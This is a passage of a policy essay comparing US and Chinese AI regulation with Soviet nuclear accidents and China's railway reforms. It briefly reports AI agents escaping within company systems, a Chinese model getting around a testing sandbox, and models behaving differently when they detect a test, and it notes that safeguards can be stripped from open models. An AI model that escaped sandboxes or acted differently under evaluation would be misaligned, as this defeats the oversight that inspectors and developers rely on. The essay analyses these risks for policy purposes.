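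China therefore separated the inspectors from the operator within 20 months, while the Soviet Union took 26 years after the Mayak explosion to move even the supervision of power reactors out of Minsredmash. China kept its lead in high-speed rail despite the slower trains and the pause. Its network grew from about 6,600 kilometers at the end of 2011 to more than 50,000 at the end of 2025, and trains returned to 350 kilometers an hour in 2017. China has had no comparable collision since.

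The railway case does not prove that China would accept a pause in AI, because the railway had no foreign rival a few months behind. Publicity also mattered, since passengers could photograph the wreck. An AI agent that escapes inside a company's own computers leaves nothing for the public to photograph, and the company may be the only one that knows.

### Would China race unbound and win?

After binding AI rules took effect in China in August 2023, Chinese developers narrowed their gap with American developers from years to months. This is direct evidence against the general claim that a country cannot regulate AI and keep up. It is weaker evidence about rules that would slow research itself, which China has been careful to avoid. Chinese developers could also build on published American research, and nobody can tell how fast they would have moved without the rules.

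People who make the race argument can fairly answer that Beijing accepts only rules that impose little burden. It dropped the fines in 2023, postponed the AI law, and has dismissed some American calls to slow down as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke. Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can "also feel the risks". These remarks are no evidence that China would slow down because the United States did.

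How much of its lead over China the United States would lose to an AI rule depends on whether the rule delays products or slows research. If the lead is six months, the low end of David Sacks's estimate, a rule that held each new model back for two months of outside testing would use up a third of it once. The loss would not grow with each model as long as research on the next one continued during the tests. A rule that slowed research by 10 percent would shorten the lead by a little over a month each year and use it up in about five years. Neither estimate includes a Chinese slowdown or any time the tests save by catching faults early.

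A lack of chips probably restricts Chinese AI more than any rule does. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs article by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official. The American lead would survive most safety rules, but it could shrink if China makes more of its own chips, whatever Congress does about safety.

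The prediction that an unregulated China will win is weakened because China does regulate AI and regulation is not its main handicap. The prediction would be stronger if American rules restricted the training of new models while Chinese rules continued to exempt research.

### Would China race unbound and suffer?

Drexel and Kelley's prediction had not come true by late 2026. No Chinese AI accident had approached Chernobyl, and the best-documented escape of that year involved an American company. But Chinese models can do similar things. The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3 got around a British testing sandbox, a sealed environment for trying out software. DeepSeek's founder and his co-authors warn in a paper that agents' behavior can be "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke.

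Three years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that China is safe. Its models were behind for most of that time, and Xu wondered whether they were advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry Americans. The escapes in both countries also suggest that much of the danger comes from the technology. Perrow made this point about systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways, and it applies equally to companies in California and Beijing.

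Even if China has a disaster, the United States cannot count on it to protect the American lead. Neither the Mayak explosion nor the R-16 fire set the Soviet Union back much. The Chinese state is richer than the Soviet state was, and after the Wenzhou train crash it showed that it can repair an institution and keep building. An accident in China could also frighten American voters into stopping their own AI industry, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl hurt reactor builders in many countries.

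### Accidents that cross borders, and faults in software

Fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, but most of the harm from the Soviet accidents stayed in the Soviet Union. An AI system connected to the internet does not tend to harm its owner's country first. According to the Qiushi essay, a single flaw in a widely used open model hurt companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and differences between national rules on disclosing flaws delayed the response.

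Americans can take less comfort from Chinese recklessness because they could be among its victims. This risk also limits Cass Sunstein's comparison of AI rules with clean air laws, which help the country that passes them whatever its rivals do. An American AI rule would prevent accidents at American companies, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that these are worth preventing, but the rule would not stop a Chinese accident from reaching American computers.

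Both governments have some reason to cooperate on AI safety. Wang, the NDRC official, said that no company, industry or country can solve AI safety alone, and called for shared warnings about flaws, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyze the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful. The September summit between Trump and Xi created a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke points out that such lines have failed before, as when Beijing declined a Pentagon call during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, and that they work only after an incident has happened.

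AI faults also differ from reactor faults in ways that both help and hinder inspectors. A company can run a model through millions of tests without destroying anything, whereas testing how an RBMK's control rods behaved in an accident could have destroyed the reactor. The company can also correct a model on its own servers for every user within hours, while the Soviet Union needed months to change the rods in its reactors. Companies cannot do this with open-weight models, which are China's most successful AI export. TC260's framework warns that outsiders can strip out an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy.

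Physicists could calculate what steam would do in an RBMK reactor once they had good enough computers, but nobody has equations that predict what a large AI model will do in a new situation. Some models also perform differently when they detect a test, while a control rod behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. An inspector who relied on test results alone could therefore approve a faulty model.

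*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI a method that engineers use for systems they cannot fully predict. The method comes from industries where accidents kill people. It treats an accident as a failure of control over a whole system, including its managers and regulators, so an analyst asks who could have intervened and what that person knew. At Chernobyl, those questions would have led to the operators who did not know what the reactivity margin was for. In an AI company, they would lead to whoever watches an agent during internal tests, which take place before a Chinese developer has to file anything with the CAC.
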